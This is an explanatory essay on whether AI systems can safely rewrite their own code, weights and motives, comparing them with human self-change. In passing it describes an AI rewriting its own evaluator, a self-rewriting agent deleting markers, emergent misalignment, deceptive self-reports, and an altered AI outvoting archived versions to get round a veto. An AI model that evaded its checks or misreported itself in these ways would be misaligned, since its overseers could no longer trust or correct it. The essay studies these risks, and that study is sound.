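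Supporters of proof reply that small risks add up, that tests measure very small risks poorly, and that a proof can cover cases there is no time to test. If each change has a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 changes. To be 95 per cent confident that failures occur less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble the situations the successor will face. Schmidhuber adds that testing how well a program performs over a whole lifetime would take that whole lifetime.

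Defenders of testing can answer that an AI would not have to make thousands of risky changes. It could leave most of its code alone, keep old versions and undo whatever went wrong. This is a strong answer as long as there is a reliable way to tell what went wrong. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evaluation and the archive stayed outside the agent's control, and the case of the deleted markers shows why that mattered. An AI with full control of its code could also rewrite the evaluator, and it would then need a reason to trust the judgement of the version of itself that used the new evaluator.

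The Löbian obstacle models an agent that must decide whether to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached, by a method it cannot check from outside. The obstacle's exact form depends on proof, so an agent that accepts good evidence escapes it. But that agent still needs a reason to rely on its future conclusions. The same question reappears in the work on expected utility as the assumption about knowing how good a later choice will be. Developers who rely on testing have so far avoided the question by keeping a fixed judge, which is a reasonable way to build a system but limits what the system may change.

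A theorem about agents that have realistic computing power and cannot assume in advance that their later choices will be good could settle much of this. It would show whether such an agent can indefinitely approve successors at least as capable as itself while keeping the total risk to its goals below a chosen limit. If one can, the Löbian obstacle is a peculiarity of formal proof. If every such agent must eventually stop changing, grow weaker or accept unlimited risk, the obstacle also applies to testing.

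Researchers could get an earlier indication by letting a self-rewriting system change its own tests over hundreds of generations and measuring each version on separate tasks that it could neither see nor alter. If the scores on these hidden tasks kept rising along with the system's own scores, its self-trust would be justified in practice, at least for tasks of that kind. If its own scores rose while the hidden ones fell, it could no longer tell which changes were improvements.

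## Whether an AI could find its motives in its code and change them

An AI that wants to change its motives has to know which part of its code to change. royf thought the idea that there is such a part was confused, because a desire is only an approximate description of what an intelligent agent does, and nobody could find it among the instructions. One can explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wanted to do it, so the word "desire" describes the agent without showing how it works. An AI that can edit its code therefore can't necessarily edit its desires.

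The critic in the thread replied with the example of an AI that decides it does not want to enjoy frozen yogurt, then alters its code until "enjoys frozen yogurt" no longer describes it. When royf asked how a machine could enjoy anything, the critic admitted that the example was sloppy and switched to an AI that gives itself a module for recognising faces. This conceded too much, because recognising faces is an ability, and royf never denied that an AI could add abilities.

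The yogurt example still works without the enjoyment. "It seeks out frozen yogurt" describes a whole system, as a temperature does. No single molecule in a kettle has a temperature, but people can heat the water to 90 degrees with a thermometer and a heater, without knowing what any molecule is doing. An AI could likewise try to change itself so that the yogurt description is no longer true. It would need a way to measure how well the description fits, and a change to its code that reduces the fit.

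A motive is a tendency to bring about some outcome by whatever means are available. It differs from a habit, which is a tendency to do one particular thing and is easier to measure. A game player that takes a piece whenever it can may have only a habit. If it also spends three moves preparing a capture that its opponent has tried to prevent, it has something more like a motive.

### Motives in a program and in a network

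In the board-game program, the nearest thing to a motive is the 3 in line 1, which makes captures valuable. But the motive also depends on line 3, which plays the move with the highest score. If line 3 played the move with the lowest score, the same 3 would make the program avoid captures. A programmer can still reverse the motive by typing one character, and can read the other lines to check what will happen.

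Now suppose that a neural network has learned the same game from experience. The same source code could run a network that avoids captures, so whatever makes this one seek them is in its weights. Swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the contents of the file but not how the network plays. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a test of how well AI systems edit the weights of other networks, scrambles networks in this way so that the systems cannot rely on remembering where a well-known model stores something. An AI therefore has to find a motive by what the weights do, because their position in the file may mean nothing.

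Some networks are more like programs. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an experiment by MIT researchers in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. The model wrote them in a single reply, without running any code. The resulting network scored 517, while a network of the same design trained for 500 million steps scored 25.

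*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) hypothesizes that an AI writing a neural network first works out a solution in symbols and then expresses it as weights. In 21 networks that an AI had written for language tasks, 99 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and 95 per cent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Whoever writes such a network could put a motive in a known place. Most current AI gets its weights from training, which provides no plan showing where a motive is.

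### Finding a disposition

While a language model works, each of its layers passes on a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Work on *persona vectors* from 2025 looks for character traits in these lists. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Take flattery as an example. The method compares the model's hidden states when it flatters with those when it does not:

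v = (average hidden state with the trait) − (average hidden state without it)

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in frank ones. The vector v is then (4, 0). To make a later answer less flattering, one adds a negative multiple of v to the hidden state while the model is running. Adding −0.5v changes a hidden state of (6, 3) to (4, 3).

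The same vector can also be used to measure the trait, since a hidden state moving along it indicates that the trait is getting stronger. A description in ordinary words thus leads to numbers that one can monitor and change, which is close to the thermometer and heater needed to answer royf.

Adding a vector to a running model leaves its weights as they were. One can make a similar change permanent by editing the matrices, the tables of weights through which a layer produces its output. If W is such a matrix and u is the direction of the trait, scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

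W′ = W − αuuᵀW

Here α is the share of the matrix's output along u that the edit removes. With u = (1, 0) and α = 0.05, the edit changes an output of (6, 3) to (5.7, 3). A researcher, or an AI with access to its own weights, could make this edit in one line of code.

The method finds only traits that somebody has thought to name. The average difference may also include something that tends to accompany the trait. For example, if flattering answers are usually longer, v may partly represent length. A trait such as flattery may be a habit of speech with no aim behind it, so finding a vector for it does not show that the model has a motive.

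Zhang and colleagues, who studied self-modifying programs, also review evidence about what happens inside language models. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2026 that a model has an internal "J-space", which works as a shared workspace that the model uses to monitor itself, recognise risks without mentioning them, and work through intermediate reasoning steps before answering. A motive that affects a decision may leave signs there. But the workspace holds what the model is dealing with at the moment, so a motive that matters only in rare situations may leave no sign until such a situation arises.

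### Reading the weights directly

An AI that could understand weights without running the network would not have to wait for such a situation. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could do this. Ahmed trained small networks of about 125,000 weights to sort images. Claude received all of a network's weights as text and had to work out what the network was for. It had no tools and could not run the network.

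It did well on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It identified the set with 90 and 92 per cent confidence, and correctly separated the ten outputs into a group of four and a group of six. Ahmed then rearranged one network's outputs so that the vehicles were in different positions. The model still found the group of four, but labelled those outputs as if they were in the standard order. For instance, it labelled output 2 as a bird, although that output now stood for aeroplanes.

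Ahmed also scrambled the values within each part of the network, which destroyed what it had learned. The model still named CIFAR-10 as its best guess, with 45 per cent confidence. It also mistook a highly accurate satellite-image network for one that sorted photographs of animals. Ahmed concludes that the model combines accurate local arithmetic with memories of famous data sets, and that it does not trace how a network gets from input to output. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and the model could not use code, so an AI with better tools might do more.

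The MIT researchers who had GPT-6 Astra write the Breakout network made the closest attempt at reading a motive. Ahmed reports that Astra could not identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to please the user). It could do so once it was able to inspect their attention patterns, which show what parts of a text a model draws on at each step. This fits the view that a motive is easier to recognise in a working system than in its stored code. It also weakens royf's objection, because a system that can read its own code can usually run a copy of it too.

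### Changing one disposition without disturbing others

A change to one disposition may affect many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave people, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It did not occur when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

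The control with legitimate requests suggests that the training changed something more general than a coding habit, perhaps the model's tendency to act against the user's interests. If many behaviours depend on one general disposition, an AI trying to change a motive may be able to change them all by finding that disposition, but it will have more difficulty changing only one.

Direct edits might be more precise than training, and WeightBench measures how precise they are. Marasini and colleagues set 42 tasks, which include reading networks, writing them and repairing faults, on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. One of the repairs is to make a language model less sycophantic. Apart from small deductions for large edits and heavy computing, the score is

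score = gain × e^(−2.23D)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and D is the loss of performance on other tests. If an edit removes 80 per cent of a fault and lowers performance on other tests by 10 percentage points, it scores about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With a 30-point loss, it scores about 0.41.

The best systems are much better at reading than at repairing:

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
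|---|---|---|
| Reading a network | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising an impossible edit | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network | 0.83 | 0.86 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted only nine of the thirteen repairs, so its score for them is not strictly comparable. Runs that the automatic audit flagged scored zero until someone could review them, so all these scores are lower bounds. Even so, the systems mostly failed to correct a particular behaviour without causing damage elsewhere, and none came close to what ordinary training achieves on language models. A score of about 0.5 for recognising impossible edits is no better than random guessing.

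Some edits work well. Ahmed describes one in which Astra raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 131,072 of its 800 million weights, or 0.016 per cent. The model also became better at following instructions. According to Marasini and colleagues, an edit can remove an obstacle that hides a skill the model already has, but it cannot supply complex knowledge that the model never learned. This may explain such successes. If motives are similar, an AI may find it easier to weaken an existing motive than to acquire a new one.

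These experiments could also miss some kinds of damage, because the tests for D measure abilities such as general knowledge. An edit that made a model less sycophantic but also less honest could score well on all of them. Emergent misalignment suggests that such side effects are possible, so a developer would have to test for changes in character as well as losses of ability.

### What language models know about themselves

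An AI could identify its motives more easily if it had some direct knowledge of them. Anthropic tested for this in 2025. Researchers recorded the pattern that a concept produces in a model's hidden states, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings. Zhang and colleagues report that such results depend heavily on the wording of the question and on which layer researchers alter.

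Other tests have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model uses information about itself that the records do not contain. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared 21 models' claims about language with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. Related work found that models can estimate their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, but they estimate another model's temperature just as well. They probably infer it from the text, as an outsider would.

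The evidence on dispositions is more encouraging. Betley and colleagues found that models can describe tendencies they acquired in training, such as a liking for risk. Vaugrante and colleagues found in 2026 that models with harmful dispositions rate themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings closely track their behavior. If these findings hold, a model might be able to report a motive before anyone has located it in the weights. However, Vaugrante and colleagues caution that a deceptive model could give false reports, and Zhang and colleagues repeat this caution.

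A correct report also does not tell a model which weights to change. People can know that they are impatient without knowing anything about the nerve cells involved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have only *quasi-introspection*: partial and unreliable self-knowledge that falls short of what their theory of self-modifying programs requires. They rate current models as follows:

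- knowledge of their own abilities is partial;
- prediction of their own behaviour is weak;
- detection of their own errors is unreliable;
- changes to themselves are shallow and soon stop helping.

This conclusion rests on a very strict standard, which requires a complete description of everything the system might change. An AI that wanted to change one motive could manage with much less. It also doesn't have to introspect if it can copy its weights and run the copy. It can then study the copy as a researcher would study any other network, by comparing hidden states and testing edits.

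### Self-training

Language models can already influence their own weights by choosing what to learn from. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model short passages and had it write notes about each one, such as a list of implications. An ordinary training procedure then adjusted the weights to fit the notes. The researchers tested the model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. They also rewarded it for notes that led to better answers, so it gradually learned to write useful ones.

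The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before seeing the passages, and 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone. Training on its own notes raised this to 39.7 per cent, and to 47.0 per cent once it had learned to write better notes. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, resulted in 46.3 per cent. In a separate experiment on visual puzzles, a model chose its own training settings and variations of the examples. Its updates succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent before it learned to choose them. Zweiger and colleagues used only puzzles they knew such a model could solve with good settings.

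When the model made a series of updates, it gradually lost what it had learned from earlier ones. Its control is also indirect, because it chooses what to study but the training procedure determines which weights change, and the model never sees them. Zweiger and colleagues note that a model has too many weights to take in as text. A model with 27 billion weights would need at least 27,000 readings, even if it could read a million weights at a time.

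Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, gave a model more freedom by letting it also design the instructions for writing its notes and choose some of the training settings. Its best result was 45.1 per cent, against 50.3 per cent with the best human-written instructions. The model's ideas quickly became similar, even when it could consult a record of what had worked before.

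The number of related methods is growing. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes some systems that train on each question as it arrives and others that have a periodic "sleep" phase, which moves recent experience into the weights. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) adds a component that learns to decide when and how a model should update itself.

A model could use self-training to change its motives without finding them first. It could write thousands of examples of an assistant behaving in the desired way and train on them. Measuring the result would then require testing how the new model behaves. The experiment with insecure code suggests that training on examples of one behaviour may also produce other, unintended ones.

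### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues report a more direct method. They gave Qwen3.5, an open language model with 27 billion weights, a copy of its own weights and a record of its answers to mathematics problems. The model could write code to inspect and change the copy, read its hidden states, and test the edited version against the original. The software blocked all ordinary training, so each new weight value had to come from code the model wrote.

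Many of the model's answers failed because they reached the length limit before finishing. In one session, the model calculated the average difference in hidden states between 20 answers that finished and 20 that did not, much as in the work on persona vectors. It first tried to weaken this difference in a late layer, which made the results worse. It then removed 5 per cent of the difference from two matrices in an early layer, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

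Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit on problems the model could not see. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions and submitted one in each of the other three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8 per cent, by adding the same amount to one setting in many layers. Fewer answers reached the length limit with this edit.

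In another task, the model received a copy of itself in which random values had replaced eight rows of one matrix. The damaged copy solved no problems. Told only that some values were corrupt, the model identified the damaged matrix because its largest value was 1,397 times the typical one. It capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, and the copy then solved 33 per cent of new problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought the copy to 55 per cent, so the other 19 changes were unnecessary and made the repair less effective.

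These experiments are good evidence that a model can improve itself by editing its own weights, but not that it can find its motives. Running on too long is a habit rather than a motive, and a report on the model's failures pointed out the problem before the model began editing. The model also tried several edits that made it worse, so it relied more on testing than on understanding. Smaller models in the same family made no edit, withdrew their edits, or submitted edits that left them unable to solve any problems.

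Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edited model went on to edit itself. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeated self-editing, with a model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. In each round, the model worked on tasks, studied its record and could then edit its weights. Any edit it kept carried over to the next round. Over four rounds it kept one edit, in the second. That edit raised the share of tasks it completed from 41.6 to 45.2 per cent, mainly because fewer of its replies reached the length limit before it had chosen an action. The edited model tried again in the remaining rounds but found nothing worth keeping.

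The methods could in principle apply to motives. If an AI can find a direction in its hidden states that separates finished answers from unfinished ones, it could look for one that separates honest answers from deceptive ones. It would need clear examples of both. Unfinished answers are easy to identify, but an AI that deceives people without being aware of it could not reliably sort its own answers into honest and deceptive ones.

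### When the successor is a new system

An AI can also help build a different system to replace it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings. This is a reason for caution because Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise their own writing, and that models better at recognising it also favour it more.

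Even if the figure is accurate, leading research is different from rewriting oneself. The research produces a new model through training and leaves the weights of the model doing the work unchanged. The index also does not measure who decides what the new model should value. An AI could lead a quarter of the research by making training faster without influencing the new model's motives.

If an AI had that influence, it would not need to find its own motives in its weights. It could choose examples and rewards for the new model, as developers do now, and test how the model behaves. Like developers, it might find that training produced something other than what it intended. Having similar motives would help only if the AI could describe them accurately enough to recognise them in a successor.

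### What would settle the matter

The question would be largely settled if a system named one of its motives beforehand, changed it, and left the rest of its character as it was. But changing one motive can alter behaviour that seems to come from another. If the 3 in line 1 of the board-game program becomes −3, the program will advance more often, although the value it assigns to advances is unchanged. Its play will stay the same in positions where no captures are possible, now or later in the game. A fair test should therefore check that behaviour stays the same in situations where the changed motive makes no difference.

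Researchers could begin with motives that they had put there themselves. They could train many copies of a model, each with a different extra motive, and keep a record of which copy has which. This would provide a known answer, as the random values did in the repair experiment. Each copy would then go through the same steps:

1. It examines its own weights and hidden states, and writes down which motive it has found.
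2. It predicts how its behaviour will change if it removes the motive, and where its behaviour will stay the same.
3. It edits its weights without seeing the final tests.
4. The researchers test the edited copy in new situations, including some in which the usual way of satisfying the motive is unavailable.

The motives should include unusual ones, because a model can easily mistake a familiar pattern for an understanding of the weights, as Ahmed's rearranged network shows. Some copies should have no extra motive, to test whether the model invents one. The researchers should also ask an unrelated model of equal ability to examine and edit the same copies. If it does as well, the copies' success comes from general skill at studying networks rather than special knowledge of themselves. The copies would still have shown that they can change their motives.

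If the copies could remove a motive only by damaging others, that would support a version of royf's view for this kind of network. The motive would be a real feature of the system's behavior, but the system could not change it without changing something else. If the copies could remove the motive and leave the others intact, that would count strongly against the view, but researchers would still have to repeat the test with motives that came from ordinary training. A motive that researchers added last, with a single set of examples, may be much easier to separate from the rest than one that developed along with everything else the model learned.

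## Whether human self-modification differs in kind or only in degree

royf argued in the comment thread that humans rewrite their own code all the time, and that an AI would differ only in degree. Researchers can train fifty copies of a network, let each one edit itself and compare the results, but they can't run that experiment on people, because each person has only one brain.

### The case for a difference of degree

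When the critic in the thread suggested an AI that gives itself a module for recognising faces, royf gave biological counterparts. The ancient Greeks developed techniques for improving memory, and trained dogs and chimpanzees recognise human faces better than untrained ones. Education, habit, drugs and surgery also change how a brain later works, so they are self-modification in the broad sense.

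The critic then asked which features of human self-rewriting an AI would have to share. royf answered that both must obey the laws of nature. The critic correctly objected that by this standard nothing could differ in kind. A glider and a rocket obey the same laws, but only the rocket can fly where there is no air. royf eventually agreed that machines may be free of constraints that come from human biology, and concluded that they hardly disagreed.

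The most general limits on self-modification apply to both humans and AIs. An AI can't foresee the behaviour of every possible program, and if a computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does, nobody can foresee the behaviour of every possible altered brain either. People, like AIs, also have to get new facts about the world from outside. A difference in kind would therefore have to be something that machines can do and people can't do at all, rather than a difference of degree that gradual improvement could close.

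### Exact tools and inexact knowledge

In *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002), the philosopher Peter Suber argues that programmable machines have a power that no earlier being had. He distinguishes the depth of a change from the precision of the tool that makes it. Coffee makes a person slightly more alert for a while, which is a shallow change. A person would need a deep change to see at a glance that there are 200 objects on a table, to switch off hearing as easily as shutting their eyes, or to believe something just by deciding to. Brain surgery can reach deep structures, but it is crude. A machine that edits its own code can make deep changes with perfect precision, down to the single character.

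Suber doesn't think machines will know which characters in their code to change. He expects a machine's mind to be about as complex and hard to understand as a human one. A machine could probably work out how to enlarge its memory or lengthen its attention span. To learn languages faster or make funnier jokes, it would have to proceed by trial and error, which he considers about as hazardous as it is in brain surgery. He calls the danger *self-mutilation*. One misplaced parenthesis could leave the machine depressed, forgetful, hostile to its friends or unable to finish a symphony. It could also destroy the machine's ability to notice or repair the damage.

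One might object that a machine able to rewrite its preferences exactly must already understand them. But exact editing requires only access, not foresight.

Suber also considers the objection that small mistakes do little harm in a neural network, because such networks usually get worse gradually rather than crash. He replies that a machine could also edit the commands that create and run the network. Even changes to the weights can be disastrous, as the damaged model in Fan and colleagues' repair experiment shows.

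Self-mutilation can also affect what a machine wants. Suber imagines one that sets out to become less self-centred and ends up willing to use violence for its own ends. Another tries to cure its migraines, botches the operation, and then cannot stop causing them. In what he calls *desire surfing*, a machine changes its code in pursuit of one desire, acquires a second as a side effect, changes its code in pursuit of that, and so on. He sees no reason why the series should end, or why it should avoid desires the original machine would have found abhorrent.

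Only an agent with limited foresight can drift this way. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would foresee the side effect and refuse the first step. People drift in a similar way without editing themselves. Suber points out that many sane adults have become something their younger selves would have deplored and are content with the result.

### Wanting to want something else

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people as having desires about their desires. An addict has a first-order desire for a drug and may also have a second-order desire to be rid of that craving. Frankfurt distinguished wanting to feel a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving to understand it, without wanting it to make him take the drug. Frankfurt cared most about which desire someone wants to act on. An unwilling addict doesn't want to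 act on the craving, while a willing one is happy to. Frankfurt called an addict with no preference either way a "wanton".

Suber compares people with machines by separating knowing what to change from making the change. People who want to stop drinking often know what to do, such as going to Alcoholics Anonymous, but find it hard to keep doing it. A machine would find it very hard to work out which changes to its code would remove a craving, but once it knew, making them would be almost clerical.

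A recovering drinker who has a 95 per cent chance of resisting each evening has only about a 1 per cent chance of staying sober for 90 evenings. A machine that knew the right edit would have to prefer sobriety only long enough to install it.

That advantage can also work against reform. Suber notes that if a machine's craving is stronger than its wish to reform, it has no reason to install the cure, even if it only has to press a button. It might even delete the wish to reform, because that wish makes it feel guilty. He concludes that self-modification favours whichever desire is stronger, whether first-order or second-order. If the machine's craving is stronger on only one evening in twenty, that evening may be enough for it to remove the wish to reform for good, while a person who gives in can try again the next day.

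### Protecting oneself from a later self

People who expect their resolve to weaken can arrange in advance for this not to affect what they do. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax. Jon Elster made the episode a model of imperfect rationality in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. A fully rational Ulysses would hear the song and sail on without being tied, but Ulysses knows that he wouldn't, so he gets the same result indirectly. For Elster, binding oneself means setting up some process in the outside world, such as a rope and a crew under orders.

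Suber suggests similar precautions for machines. A machine could give a change a time limit, after which its old code returns automatically. It could experiment only when it has no important work and cannot harm anyone. It could also write a "living will" that authorises others to restore it from a back-up if the change goes wrong in ways it defined beforehand.

A machine that can edit all of its own code can remove a time limit as it can any other rule there, so something outside the machine has to enforce the limit. Ulysses also needed an external restraint, the rope that tied him to the mast, but for the opposite reason, since he could not edit his desires.

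Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons*, his 1984 book on rationality and personal identity. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to think of the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. It is not clear that she should keep her promise, because the man asking is sane and the man she made the promise to seems to be gone.

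Suber's machines raise the same problem. He thinks restoring a machine may be justified if it has made itself incompetent, much as friends may sober someone up before a wedding. But if the changed machine is competent and likes what it has become, restoring it overrides its will, which he compares to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim.

However, a back-up keeps the earlier self available, which has no human parallel. The nobleman's wife can only remember what he was like at 25, whereas an AI's operators could start up the old version and question it. Suber imagines Hal 1.0 making an altered copy, Hal 1.1. Hal 1.0 could erase the copy, erase itself and leave the copy, keep both, or adopt the changes and discard the copy. Each version might want to erase the other. Suber adds that if such machines were persons, questions about murder and suicide would arise before any question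 about self-improvement.

An AI might also give its archived versions a veto over further changes. This would protect its original goals as long as the old versions kept the veto. If a majority could override it and every new version had a vote, an altered AI could make many small, harmless-looking changes until the new versions outnumbered the old.

### Choices that one cannot judge beforehand

A back-up is useful only to someone who can tell whether the change was an improvement. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about choices where this is hard to judge in advance. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but becoming a vampire has changed their tastes. Someone who has never been a vampire cannot know what it is like, and so cannot compare it with staying human. Paul thinks having a first child is similar,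 because nobody can imagine the experience beforehand and it changes what the parent cares about. She suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to find out who they would become.

Trial copies would solve part of this problem for a machine. A chess program whose only goal is to win could have an altered copy play 1,000 games and then count the copy's wins, without needing to know what it is like to be the copy. If a machine did care what it is like, the copy's enthusiastic report would be no more helpful than the vampires' reports. A temporary change would help more, since the machine could return to its old values with its memories of the change intact, but it would then judge those memories by its old values.

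Agnes Callard examines a more gradual process in her 2018 book *Aspiration*. A student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music takes a class because she hopes to come to love the music. She cannot fully appreciate this reason yet, since the class is supposed to teach her to appreciate it. If she only wanted a good grade, she could stop listening once she had it. Callard calls the student's reason *proleptic* because it rests on a value that she grasps only dimly, and she accepts that her grasp is inadequate.

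Callard's student may still be acting on her present desires, as a defender of goal preservation can argue, because she already wants to become someone who loves music. But that desire doesn't specify what she will love about music or how much it will matter to her. She works these out as she listens, and her standards change along with her taste. Editing a value directly requires knowing in advance which value to write. A machine that trained itself on music over several months would be more like the student. It would be less able to predict its future values, but it could acquire values that it couldn't have specified at the start.

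### What people can measurably change about themselves

Personality research provides the best measurements of how far people can change on purpose. It mostly studies the "Big Five" broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and openness. Gander and Wagner report in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (2023) that most people want to change some of their traits, usually ones that they and others think they lack. Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues review structured programmes that help people change in line with goals they endorse in *Volitional Personality Development*.

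The size of such changes is usually given as *d*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of psychotherapy or other clinical treatment. Traits changed by a *d* of 0.37 over an average of 24 weeks. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size moves someone from the middle of a group to above about 64 per cent of it. Emotional stability changed the most, followed by extraversion. The changes were still present at later follow-ups, and the type of therapy made little difference.

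The psychologist Brent Roberts, who worked on the review, writes that the average study had only 91 participants and that nobody knows what the active ingredient is. In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) also call the mechanisms behind such programmes largely unclear. So people can change themselves without understanding how, and so can an AI that relies on testing.

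A randomised trial with 1,523 people without a clinical diagnosis tested a smartphone app that coached them for three months. Self-ratings rose by a *d* of 0.52 for traits that people wanted to increase and fell by 0.58 for traits they wanted to decrease. Ratings by friends, relatives and partners changed less, rising by 0.35 and falling by 0.22, and the fall could have been chance. The changes in both kinds of rating were still present three months after the coaching ended.

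These figures may be somewhat too favourable. The control group waited only one month before starting the app, so the randomised comparison covers only a third of the programme. The observers' ratings are better evidence than the participants' own, although friends may have known about the coaching too.

*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* found that digital coaching changed some parts of a trait more than others. The strongest changes were in anxiety, sociability, productivity and organisation. The paper suggests that people may put most effort into the parts they find most desirable, so someone coached in extraversion may become more sociable without becoming much more assertive. Human self-change can therefore be somewhat precise, though far less so than editing a line of code.

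Addiction, which both Frankfurt and Suber use as an example, seems an especially hard case. Patients in treatment for substance use changed the least in the 2017 review. In *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)*, Juchem et al. found that substance use tends to go with increases in impulsive traits, and that reductions in use go with lower neuroticism and greater conscientiousness. Few of the studies looked at treatment, and methods varied widely across the research as a whole. If drug use does make people more impulsive, it weakens the ability they would need to stop, much as a bad edit can damage the part of a machine that makes repairs.

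People are also poor judges of how much personality changes. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants expected the Big Five personality traits to change less than nearly all the others. In records of 166,971 people in four countries, these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. The participants were estimating averages, not their own futures, but someone who thinks personality is nearly fixed is unlikely to do what Parfit's nobleman did and prepare for a change in their own.

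None of these studies measured whether people changed their deepest goals. A more sociable person may want the same things from life as before.

### When drugs or electrodes change what someone wants

Brain interventions can affect motivation more directly. Some drugs that treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. As a side effect, they give a minority of patients a compulsion to gamble, which usually fades after patients stop the drug or lower the dose.

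In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted deep in his brain. When the current was on, he could move, but he was manic and medication did not control the mania. When it was off, he was of sound mind but bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask him what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

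This is about as close as medicine comes to Suber's back-up. The doctors could bring back the patient's earlier state of mind and let it decide, as a machine's living will would. But the electrodes could only switch one disturbance on and off. They could not restore everything the man had been on an earlier date, and nobody could have tested the current on a duplicate of him first.

### People, explicit programs and neural networks compared

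Suber's perfectly precise machine is more like the board-game program, whose motive is a number in line 1, than like a trained network. A comparison with people needs to treat such programs and trained networks separately.

| | People | Programs with explicit goals | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading oneself | Partial introspection; no view of one's own brain cells | Complete text, often understandable | Complete weights, mostly hard to understand |
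| Precision of change | Low; practice, drugs and surgery affect many things at once | Exact, and the effects are often traceable | Exact for each weight, but with side effects on behaviour |
| Testing on a copy | Impossible | Easy | Easy with enough hardware |
| Undoing | Slow and partial, except that some drugs wear off | Complete if the old version survives | Complete if the old weights survive |
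| Foresight | Rough, based on habit and other people's experience | Proof in simple cases, testing in others | Mostly testing |

The entries assume that the machine has full access to its own code and is free to copy itself. Many AI systems have neither.

People and AIs differ by degree in how well they can read their own minds, how precisely they can change them and how well they can foresee the results. People have some knowledge of their own minds, and better brain scans could give them more. Neural networks fall between people and explicit programs on all three, since a network may learn less about its motives from its complete weights than a person learns from a frank friend. Suber thinks humans may one day have precise tools for changing their brains, and would get them before knowing how to use them.

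Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence suggests another possible difference in kind. As Suber reports, Turing thought that a learning machine changes only minor rules, while the rules that govern its learning, which he compared to the Constitution of the United States, stay fixed. Human education seems to work like this, because it uses the brain's ways of learning without redesigning them. An AI might also rewrite the rules that govern its learning. But a network trained by an unchanging procedure doesn't change those rules either, so this difference does not separate people from all machines.

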